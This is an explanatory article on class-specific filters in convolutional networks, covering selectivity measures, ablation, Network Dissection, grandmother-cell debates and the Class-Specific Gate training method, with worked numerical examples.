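# Class-specific filters and the interpretability of convolutional networks

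## What a filter is and what it means for it to be class-specific

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by passing it through layers of filters, which are small learned pattern-matchers. A filter is class-specific if it responds strongly to images of one class, or a few, and weakly to images of all others. A class is a label the network can assign, such as "cat" or "plane". According to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), CNNs dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020; since 2021, transformers, an architecture first used for language processing, have largely replaced them.

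After ordinary training, a late filter in a CNN usually responds to several classes, and each class relies on several filters. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls this many-to-many relation filter-class entanglement and argues that it is one of the main obstacles to understanding a CNN. The paper proposes training the network so that each filter in its last convolutional layer responds to one or a few classes. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a network easier to explain, and much of the disagreement depends on how the last layers convert an image into a decision.

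### From an image to class scores

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of numbers called weights. In Li and colleagues' teaching example, a filter measures 5 by 5 by 3 and so has 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the 75 products and a constant called the bias. The sum is large when the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so its responses form a 28-by-28 map, called the filter's channel. A layer with six filters produces six channels. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative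 response with zero.

The next layer takes the stack of six channels as its input image, so its filters match combinations of the patterns that the previous layer detected. Depth therefore lets a network match larger structures. Filters in the first layer tend to pick out edges and colour contrasts, while later ones match things such as eyes and letters, which Li and colleagues mention, or car headlights, an example from *CNN Explainer*, an interactive teaching tool by Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020). Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the channels, for instance by keeping only the largest response in each small block. Researchers often use "unit" to mean a single channel of a convolutional layer or a single neuron of a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input.

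Training runs labelled images through the network and uses backpropagation to adjust all the weights in small steps so that the right label receives a higher score. The usual training objective depends only on the final scores, so it does nothing directly to make a filter respond to only one class.

After the last convolutional layer, the network has to turn a stack of maps into a classification. Older designs fed every number in every map into fully connected layers. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to the average of its responses over all positions. The network had exactly one final channel per class, and the averages went straight into the last step as class scores, so a person could read each channel as a map of confidence in one class. The change did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard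 set of small photographs in ten classes. The error was 10.41 per cent with average pooling, 11.59 per cent with a fully connected layer, and 10.88 per cent when that layer had dropout, a common safeguard against memorising the training images.

Lin and colleagues thus had class-aligned channels by design, but only at the very end, where the channels were in effect the output. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, a classifier's output layer is class-selective by definition. The open question concerns the layer before it. Many later networks put a linear classifier between the pooled channels and the scores, with one weight for each pair of channel and class. To compute a class's score, the classifier multiplies each channel's average by its weight for that class and adds the results, so any channel can count for or against any class. The softmax then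 converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built networks of this form with 1,024 final channels and 1,000 classes, which makes just over a million weights.

### A worked example

A hypothetical network has three filters in its last layer and two classes, cat and dog. In the entangled version, all three filters respond to both animals. In the class-specific version, filters 1 and 2 respond to cats and filter 3 responds to dogs.

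| Network | Quantity | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | Average response | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| | Weight for cat | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| | Contribution to cat | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **1.3** |
| | Weight for dog | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 | |
| | Contribution to dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | **0.8** |
| Class-specific | Average response | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| | Weight for cat | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | |
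| | Contribution to cat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | **1.3** |
| | Weight for dog | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | |
| | Contribution to dog | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.1** |

Both networks predict "cat". After the softmax, the probability of cat is about 62 per cent for the entangled network and about 77 per cent for the class-specific one, but the difference comes from the numbers chosen for this example and doesn't favour either design.

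Someone reading the entangled network can report that filter 1 added 0.8 to the cat score and 0.4 to the dog score, that filter 2 favoured dog by 0.3, and that filter 3 favoured cat by 0.4. This account is exact but nearly useless as an explanation, because the reader can't describe what filter 1 responds to beyond "something that cats and dogs share". The account of the class-specific network is shorter. Two cat filters responded strongly and the dog filter barely responded, so the network predicted cat. The reader still doesn't learn what in the image set off the cat filters. It could be whiskers, but it might also be a sofa if most of the cats in the training images were sitting on one.

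Real networks are less tidy than the class-specific half of the table. Liang and colleagues define an ideal case using a gate matrix, whose values from 0 to 1 state how far each filter belongs to each class. Filters are ideally class-specific if some matrix assigns every filter to exactly one class and the network still classifies about as well when, for each image, all channels that do not belong to the image's true class are blocked. This test requires the true label in advance, so it can check the filters but cannot classify new images. In practice, Liang and colleagues relax the ideal and let similar classes share filters, since cars and trucks, for example, have many features in common. A filter may also respond a little to the wrong classes if the response has little effect on the prediction.

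When filters are entangled, any combination of them could stand for a concept. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *PICNN*, a later method for training class-specific filters, that a layer of N filters has 2 to the power N combinations. The small network that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 64 filters in its last convolutional layer, which allows about 18 billion billion combinations. This figure somewhat exaggerates the reader's difficulty, because it counts the combinations a layer could use rather than those a trained network does use. A linear classifier that connects 64 channels to ten classes has only 640 weights, but that is still more than a person can make sense of when the filters' meanings are unknown.

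### Selectivity, ablation and heat maps

The selectivity index is the most common measure in this literature of how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted it from neuroscience. To compute it, we average the unit's channel over all positions to get one number per image, then average that number over the test images of each class. The index is the difference between the highest class average and the mean of the other class averages, divided by their sum. An index of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class on average, and 1 means that it responds to only one class. A unit that averages 0.9 on its best class and 0.1 on the rest has an index of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the entangled filter 1 averaged 0.8 on cats and 0.7 on dogs, its index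 would be 0.1 / 1.5, or about 0.07.

The index leaves out a good deal of information about a unit's responses. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low value. A high value, in turn, doesn't mean that a unit favours only one class. Suppose that, out of ten classes, a unit averages 0.9 on cars, 0.9 on trucks and zero on the other eight. The mean of the nine classes other than "car" is then 0.1, and the index is 0.8, the same as for a unit that averages 0.9 on cars and 0.1 on every other class. The index also doesn't depend on the overall size of the responses, so averages of 0.009 and 0.001 give 0.8 as well. Other measures, such as the mutual information score that Liang and colleagues propose, capture different aspects of selectivity.

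A selective response is only a correlation. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers ablate it: they silence the unit in the trained network and see what the network can no longer do. Morcos and colleagues did this by fixing the unit's activity at zero. For a convolutional filter, they did so across its whole channel. They were surprised to find that fixing the activity at its average value instead did more damage. The measured importance of a unit therefore depends partly on what replaces its response.

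Ablating, or silencing, the entangled filter 1 in the toy network lowers the cat score to 0.5 and the dog score to 0.4, so the answer stays "cat". In the class-specific network, silencing filter 1 lowers only the cat score, to 0.6, and the answer is still "cat" because filter 2 is still responding. The dog score wins, by 0.1 to 0, only when both cat filters are silent. Leavitt and Morcos warn about this kind of redundancy. If several units carry the same property, removing one has little effect, which can lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that the property does not matter. They add that ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit present, so it cannot settle whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place.

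Averaging throws away the positions of the responses, and a class activation map recovers them. Zhou and colleagues obtain the map by applying the classifier's weights to the whole channels instead of to their averages. With three channels, the value of the map at position (x, y) is

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + w₃f₃(x, y)

where f₁(x, y) is the response of filter 1 at that position and w₁ is its weight for the class in question. Adding up the map over all positions gives back the class score (Zhou and colleagues pool by summing, which differs from averaging only by a constant factor and leaves out the bias). The map is therefore an exact breakdown of the score by place. Enlarged to the size of the image, it becomes a heat map of the regions that raised the score. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" lit up the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat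 lower part. What the map does not show is which filter was responsible, because it adds all the channels together. In the class-specific toy network that matters less, since the cat map contains only the two cat channels.

### Three senses of "easier to explain"

Researchers who call a network more interpretable can mean at least three things. One is that people can name its filters. Guo and colleagues describe interpretability this way, as the alignment of filters with class-level concepts that people understand. A filter can also be named after part of an object. Guo and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier method by Zhang, Wu and Zhu, which encourages each filter to respond to one part, such as an animal's eyes. The name "eye filter" is more informative about what the network has learned than "cat filter", but people need another tool to find out which part a filter responds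 to, whereas class-specific methods record each filter's class during training.

Another sense of interpretability is that a person can trace a decision to named filters. In any network, entangled or not, the linear classifier shows how much each filter contributes to a decision, but it doesn't name the filters. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, count linear models among the most interpretable techniques because each coefficient measures how sensitive the output is to one input. They also caution that the learned features inside a network may encode spurious correlations unless training constrains them, in which case the coefficient is clear but the feature it applies to is not. In the entangled toy network, for example, we know every filter's contribution but have no name for any of the filters.

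The remaining sense is that a person can predict how changing a filter will change the output. For a single image and a filter in the last layer, this is arithmetic, since silencing the filter removes exactly its contribution from each score. It is harder to predict, for images not yet run through the network, that silencing certain filters will stop it from recognizing cats without affecting how well it recognizes dogs. A filter's name helps with that only if the name is accurate and no unnamed filter can do the same job, because otherwise the network may work just as well without the named filter.

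Researchers have taken three broad positions on class-specific filters:

- Ordinary training already produces units that respond to particular kinds of object, as Zhou and colleagues hold, so the task is to find those units and name them.
- Ordinary training leaves filters and classes too entangled to read, as Liang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues hold, so the training itself should push each filter towards one class or a few.
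- Selective single units are a poor guide to how a network works, as Morcos and colleagues and Leavitt and Morcos hold, so explanations should look at patterns across many units.

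## The view that object-selective units appear without being asked for

Some networks learned to detect beds, lamps and aeroplanes even though their training labels included none of these objects. This is the best evidence that ordinary training already produces units we can name. The idea that one cell might represent one thing came earlier, from neuroscience.

### Grandmother cells and localist units

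In 1969 Charles Gross and two colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex that responded selectively to pictures of hands. Gross later recalled being nervous about calling it a "hand cell" (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*). At about the same time Jerry Lettvin of MIT proposed the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother. Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* traces the term to him. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported something close to it in human patients, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. One patient had a neuron that responded to various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but, as Nature News (2005) reported, not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

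Neuroscientists agree that such selective neurons exist but disagree about what to call them. Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the most selective neurons in the Aniston study would respond to between 50 and 150 people or objects if experimenters had time to find the right images. Many took this as evidence against grandmother cells. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, replies that the estimate rules out very little. He and his colleagues examined a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words, and found that each unit responded to roughly 50 words. The unit for DOG responded most strongly to DOG, but it also responded above its baseline to LOG and FOG. Whether a cell "stands for" one thing therefore depends partly on how much weight we give to its weaker responses, and the same is true of filters.

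A localist unit represents one thing. The alternative is a distributed code, in which a pattern across many units represents each thing and each unit is part of many patterns. Psychologists have usually favoured distributed codes because similar inputs produce overlapping patterns, which helps a network handle new inputs.

Bowers and colleagues looked for localist units in recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another so that the network can hold earlier items while new ones arrive. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to take in a list of up to nine invented words, one at a time, and then reproduce them in order. Each word combined one of ten opening sounds, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings, which allows 1,000 words, and 300 of these were used in training. The researchers then presented all 1,000 words singly and recorded every hidden unit. Unit 18 was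 strongly active for every word containing K and nearly inactive for every other word.

They measured selectivity as the gap between a unit's weakest response to a word with a given letter and its strongest response to a word without it. Any value above zero means that the unit's responses to the two groups of words do not overlap, so the measure is much stricter than the selectivity index, which compares only averages. Unit 18 scored 0.73. The 33 units that scored at least 0.1 in absolute value covered 23 of the 30 letters. Four of these units worked in reverse, switching off in response to one letter.

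The same network developed no such units when it learned words one at a time, or when it learned lists from a vocabulary of only 30 words. Bowers and colleagues explain this by the "superposition catastrophe", in which several distributed patterns active at once blend together and can't be identified individually. With 30 words, the network could perform well enough by choosing the most likely familiar ones, but with 300 there were too many candidates. Separate units avoid the problem. In the University of Bristol's example, if the names RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY each have their own unit, all three can be active together without ambiguity. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), the group had already found localist units for both letters and whole words, and more of them appeared as the network had to hold more words at once.

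Even these units were not always necessary. Two responded selectively to the vowel I. Silencing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing I, but silencing the other, with a nearly perfect selectivity of 0.99, had no effect. On average, silencing a unit that switched on for a letter caused failure on about a quarter of the words containing that letter.

The explanation doesn't transfer directly to an image classifier, which handles one image at a time. A photograph of a room contains several objects, which may create a similar demand, but the experiments on word lists do not test that. Bowers also reports an exception to his rule. A simple network that learned to identify people from one photograph at a time, with several photographs of each person, had 16 localist units among its 500 hidden units. Bowers left open whether these units arose because the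 network mapped several photographs to one person or because of the nature of the images. An image classifier also maps many different pictures to one label.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs, each with one of 205 scene labels such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". No label named an object. They chose scenes because a scene has obvious parts, which are the objects in it. When a network learns to recognize objects instead, it is hard to say what parts it should learn, since many ways of dividing up a dog would work equally well.

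"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first tests whether the network relies on objects. The test starts with a correctly classified photograph and removes one object at a time, always the one whose removal least lowers the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassifies the image. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the simplified bedrooms and the window in only 21 per cent. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96 per cent.

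To find out what each unit responded to, Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through the network and picked out those that activated the unit most strongly. They then located the responsible part of each image by covering an 11-pixel-wide square at each of about 5,000 positions and recording how much the response changed. Raters saw the top 60 images for each unit, cropped to the responsible regions. They described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. The unit's precision was the share of the 60 images that fitted the theme.

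Zhou and colleagues accepted a unit's theme if its precision was above 75 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer passed. Most accepted themes in the early layers were of the sort "blue" or "vertical lines", while objects and scenes became common in the later layers. In the last convolutional layer, after pooling, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of these responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. A network with the same architecture trained on object labels had fewer object units than the scene network, although it did have 15 for dogs.

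The number of units for an object class correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a set of labelled scenes (0.54). The task therefore rewarded having a bed detector, even though the network was not explicitly trained to detect beds.

This evidence is limited because it uses only each unit's 60 strongest images out of 200,000. A unit whose 60 strongest images nearly all show lamps might still ignore most lamps, or respond moderately to many other things. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by testing units as detectors on fully labelled photographs, where many performed well. But Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, later disputed that such units should be called object detectors.

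### Network Dissection

Human raters are slow, and their free descriptions are hard to compare across networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with an automatic test based on a collection of images in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. The test treats each unit as if it were trying to outline a concept:

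1. Run every labelled image through the network and keep the unit's channel.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's responses exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, compare the mask with the pixels that people labelled with that concept, over the whole collection.
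5. Give the unit the name of its best-matching concept, provided the match exceeds 0.04.

The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the label) / (pixels in either one)

It is 1 if the two coincide exactly and 0 if they never overlap. The threshold of 0.04 looks very low. Suppose, for example, that the collection has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in total. Each unit's mask then covers about 50,000 pixels.

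| Unit | Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap | Union | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lamp | 80,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 | 0.083 | Accepted |
| B | Chair | 80,000 | 5,000 | 125,000 | 0.040 | Just fails |
| C | Sky | 1,500,000 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 0.033 | Rejected |

Unit A counts as a lamp detector even though 80 per cent of its mask lies outside lamps and it misses seven-eighths of the lamp pixels. Unit B would pass if slightly more than a tenth of its mask lay on chairs. Unit C fails even though its whole mask lies on sky, because a small mask can't cover a large area. A unit with a low IoU can therefore be a fairly good detector or a rather poor one. Bau and colleagues present the 0.04 threshold as a convention. They found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks.

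Human raters also judged the automatic names, using units for which raters had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, against 91 per cent of names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Some automatic names were wrong because the list of concepts didn't include what the unit responded to. One unit that people called a "windows" detector best matched the texture "chequered".

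#### The rotation test

The most important experiment in the 2017 work tests whether random mixtures of units are just as interpretable as single units, as earlier researchers had reported. If they were, meaningful concepts would lie in every direction, not just in those of single units. Single units would then not be special, and naming them would be arbitrary.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. Take a layer with only two units, where f₁ responds to cats and f₂ to dogs. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

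g₁ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

g₂ = −0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

The unit g₁ now responds to both animals. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can recover the cat response by computing 0.71g₁ − 0.71g₂. With the next layer adjusted to match, the network makes exactly the same predictions as before.

They applied a random rotation of this kind to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, an early CNN, trained on scenes. The number of different concepts that matched some unit fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation left accuracy unchanged by construction, so neither the task nor good performance guarantees that concepts will align with single units, although ordinary training had aligned many of them. A longer follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that single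 units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of directions.

This is the best argument for reading single units. Some concepts may still exist only as combinations of units, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a concept will often align with several units together. More recent work has therefore looked beyond single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" as any single number computed from the input, including a weighted mixture of neurons or a feature that a second network has extracted from a layer.

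The number of detectors depends on the training. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers. Deeper designs tended to have more, and scene labels produced more than object labels did. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a layer's responses to speed up training, reduced the number significantly. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its layers more easily during training. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

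### What single units do in a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network uses the units that match concepts. They studied VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 scene classes. They changed the procedure slightly, marking the top 1 per cent of responses and using a separate network to label the pixels. That network made many mistakes, with an average IoU of only 23.4 per cent on objects. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

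Unit 150 matched aeroplanes, with an IoU of 9 per cent. The scene labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "aeroplane", and photographs of these places do not always show one. Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs that had not been used to train the network. A threshold on the unit's strongest response separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 85.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still carry a good deal of information about whether the object is present.

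To see what the units do, researchers silenced them and measured how well the network could still tell one scene class from all the others. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units silenced in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
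| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers had ranked the units on the training images and measured the damage on new ones, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images. Across the 365 classes, silencing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

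Bau and colleagues also examined a network that had learned to generate images of churches from unlabelled photographs. Turning off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. The network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Object units can therefore appear without labels, although the jigsaw and colouring networks had few of them.

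### An object detector need not be a class-specific filter

These results do not show that ordinary training already produces class-specific filters, and the researchers did not claim that they do. A scene network's classes are scenes, so a bed detector that responds to part of a bedroom should respond just as well to a bed in a hotel room. Zhou and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes, because many scene classes share the same objects. A unit can therefore be highly selective for an object and still be entangled in Liang and colleagues' sense, since it serves several output classes. Something similar can happen with object labels. ImageNet labels dogs by breed, so a unit that responds to dogs in general spans many classes.

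The ski-resort experiment fits this picture. Choosing the twenty most important units for each of 365 classes gives 7,300 selections from only 512 units, so on average a unit is in the top twenty for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that matched concepts best were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none tended to match less well. If that holds generally, it is a problem for attempts to make filters readable by tying each to one class. A network with 512 filters and 365 classes would have fewer than two filters per class, and it could keep a general "tree" filter only by letting many classes share it. However, Network Dissection scores filters on how well they match visible things such as trees and snow, so a filter that responded to ski resorts as a whole might score low for that reason alone.

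These researchers also did not claim that every unit has a meaning, or that networks represent information only through units that do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 115 units without an object may reflect incomplete learning or an additional code based on textures or parts, and say they cannot rule out the latter. Bau and colleagues note in 2020 that their method relies on interpretable units emerging during training, and they call training networks with better-separated units an open problem.

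## Training filters to serve one class

The scene classifiers that Bau and colleagues studied had detectors for snow and trees, but many scene classes shared each detector. Liang and colleagues try to limit this sharing by changing how the network trains. They compare the process to cellular differentiation, in which stem cells develop into specialised cells such as neurons and astrocytes. Early in training, a filter could end up serving any class, and their method pushes it towards one.

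### The case for separating filters by class

Methods such as Network Dissection interpret a network after training. Liang and colleagues object that such methods can identify the main pattern a filter responds to but leave the filter as entangled as before. Guo and colleagues add that an explanation produced after training may not reflect what the network computes, and Ji and colleagues make the same complaint in their survey. They reserve the term "self-interpretable" for networks whose structure yields an explanation along with the prediction. Training class-specific filters has a similar aim, because it produces both the filters and a table of the classes each filter serves.

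*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a practical example of the problems shared filters cause. It describes a system that carries out requests such as "make this a cat" by amplifying the filters associated with cats. An early version counted one filter as a cat filter even though its selectivity was 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, and requests to turn a dog into a cat sometimes raised the probability of "dog". Using each filter only for the class it responded to most selectively raised the success rate from 58.9 to 76.3 per cent. This rule solved part of the problem without changing how the network was trained.

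Liang and colleagues give several reasons to expect that training can do more. Late filters already respond to things related to the classes. The filters in an ordinary layer also overlap a good deal in what they detect, which leaves room for some of them to specialise. Class labels supply information that unsupervised methods lack, and Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 that those methods cannot separate the different properties of an image without built-in assumptions. A classifier's training images already have labels, so using those labels to separate the filters requires no extra labelling.

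### Forerunners with a fixed assignment

Before 2020, researchers trained class-specific filters to improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' label consistent neural network (2017) applied the class labels directly to hidden layers. According to Guo and colleagues, this counteracts vanishing gradients, where the training signal weakens as backpropagation carries it to earlier layers. Wang, Morariu and Davis (2018) built a bank of filters to detect the small patches that distinguish similar categories, and Martinez and colleagues (2019) used such a bank to recognise actions in video.

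All of these researchers decided before training which filters would belong to which class. Liang and colleagues describe the designs as giving every class the same number of filters, with each filter in principle responding to one class. That makes the assignment easy to read but may not suit the data. Cats, for example, might vary more than planes and need more filters. Guo and colleagues similarly object that nobody knows the best number of filters for each class in advance. A learned assignment could also show something about the classes, such as which are similar enough to share filters.

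Other methods learn to group filters but do not tie the groups to classes. Shen and colleagues (2021), for example, cluster the filters during training so that each filter comes to represent an object part or another image region with a clear meaning. A filter for eyes could serve cats, dogs and horses.

### The Class-Specific Gate

Liang and colleagues call their method the Class-Specific Gate (CSG). During training, an image can take either of two paths through the end of the network. On the standard path, every channel of the last convolutional layer goes to the classifier, as in any CNN. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each channel by a gate, a number from 0 to 1. A gate of 0 blocks the channel, and a gate of 1 lets it through unchanged. The gate matrix G holds these gates, with one row for each class and one column for each filter. The image's label selects the row, so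 a photograph labelled "cat" uses the cat row. Both paths use the same filters and the same classifier.

The aim is a network that classifies well on both paths. The measure of error is cross-entropy (CE), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is 0 if that probability is 1, and 0.69 if it is a half. Write y for the true label, ŷ for the probabilities from the standard path and ŷᴳ for those from the gated path. The ideal version of the problem is to find the network weights that minimise

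CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ × (the lowest CE(y, ŷᴳ) that any permitted G can achieve)

where λ₁ sets how much the gated path counts. A gate matrix is permitted only if every column is one-hot, meaning that it contains a single 1 and is otherwise 0. Each filter then belongs to exactly one class.

This version has two drawbacks. First, several classes often share a high-level feature, but one-hot columns prevent them from sharing the filter that detects it. Second, a layer with 64 filters and ten classes has 10 to the power 64 possible assignments, and gradient descent cannot move from one to another, because it changes numbers in small steps and no valid matrices lie between two one-hot matrices.

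Liang and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. A gate may take any value from 0 to 1, provided that the largest gate in each column is exactly 1. This condition gives every filter at least one class. Without it, the network could keep the gates small by shrinking all of them together and making the filters' responses larger to compensate. A penalty then discourages sharing. If ‖G‖₁ is the sum of all the gates and g is a chosen cap, the penalty in its simplest form is

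d(‖G‖₁, g) = ‖G‖₁ − g if the sum is above the cap, and 0 otherwise.

The cap can't be lower than the number of filters, since each column contributes at least 1 to the sum. The full loss has three terms:

L = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁CE(y, ŷᴳ) + λ₂d(‖G‖₁, g)

The first term keeps the ordinary classifier accurate. The second requires the network to recognise each class from the filters whose gates are open for that class. The third limits the number of open gates. Training adjusts the gates together with the network's weights, so it determines how many filters each class gets and which classes share them.

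### A worked example of the gates

Suppose a layer has three filters and two classes, and that after training the cat row is (1, 0, 1) and the dog row is (0, 1, 0.5). Filter 1 serves only cats, and filter 2 serves only dogs. Filter 3 serves cats at full weight and dogs at half weight, perhaps because it responds to fur.

The gates add up to 3.5. Liang and colleagues measure how sparse a gate matrix is by its L1-density, the sum of the gates divided by the number of gates. Here it is 3.5/6, or about 0.58. The lowest possible value is 3/6, or 1/2, because each of the three columns must contain a 1. In general, the minimum is 1 divided by the number of classes. With a cap of 3, the penalty would be 0.5, and with a cap of 3.5 or more, it would be zero.

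Suppose the classifier's weights are (1.0, 0, 0.6) for cat and (0, 1.0, 0.4) for dog. The table shows how both paths process one photograph of each animal.

| Photograph | Path | Responses reaching the classifier | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Standard | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Cat | Gated by the cat row | 0.7, 0, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 69% |
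| Dog | Standard | 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 65% |
| Dog | Gated by the dog row | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 68% |

The table also helps to explain why filters specialise. Filter 2 responds to the cat photograph with 0.3, although cat is the wrong class for it. The gated path multiplies this response by 0, so changing the response would not affect the gated loss. But the gated path also blocks filter 1 whenever the label is "dog", so filter 2 has to provide most of the evidence for dogs, and its weight in the dog score rises. On the standard path, filter 2's response to a cat then adds 0.3 to the dog score, and training can reduce the error by lowering that response. If it fell to zero, the probability of "cat" on the standard path would rise from 62 to 69 per cent. Liang and colleagues explain specialisation in a similar way, saying that the two paths produce similar outputs only if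 a filter responds as little as possible to the classes that its gates exclude.

After each adjustment to the gates, the method restores the condition on the columns by dividing each column by its largest value. Suppose the penalty lowers both of filter 3's gates by 0.1, from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4). Division then gives (1, 0.44), so the cat gate returns to 1 while the dog gate ends up smaller than before. Repeated steps can close the smaller gate altogether, unless the shared filter helps the gated path enough to keep it open. After the division, the method clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1, so a gate that a step has pushed to −0.05 becomes 0.

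Adding the three terms at every step did not work well. The gated path blocks most channels, so it sends a much weaker training signal back to the filters than the standard path does. Liang and colleagues instead alternated the paths by epoch (one pass through the training images). In a gated epoch, the second and third terms of the loss adjusted both the gates and the network. In a standard epoch, the first term adjusted only the network. On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three was gated. Accuracy went up and down with the alternation early in training, but it ended slightly higher than when both paths ran together.

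For testing, Liang and colleagues drop the gates, which require the true label, and run only the standard path. The finished classifier is an ordinary CNN whose filters were trained differently. The gate matrix isn't used in prediction and serves only as a guide to the filters.

### The mutual information score

A gate matrix records which filters the method assigned to a class, but the filters may not respond as assigned. Liang and colleagues check their responses with a measure based on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For filter k and class c, they calculate

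M(k, c) = mutual information between the average response of filter k and whether the image belongs to class c.

Each filter's highest value identifies its best-matched class. The mutual information score is the average of these highest values over all the filters.

The scale depends on the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, knowing nothing about an image leaves an uncertainty of 0.325 about whether it is, say, a car (in natural-logarithm units, which the software that Liang and colleagues used returns). No filter can score more than that. The following hypothetical filters are either on or off for every image of a class:

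| Filter is on for | Highest mutual information with any class |
|---|---|
| Cars only | 0.325 |
| Cars and trucks | 0.186 |
| Five of the ten classes | 0.075 |
| Every class except cars | 0.325 |

A filter that splits its response between two classes therefore scores much lower, as it should. The last row shows a less desirable result. A filter that switches off for cars and on for everything else gets the highest possible score, because the absence of a response identifies a car with certainty. Its selectivity index would be low, because no class has an average response well above the others.

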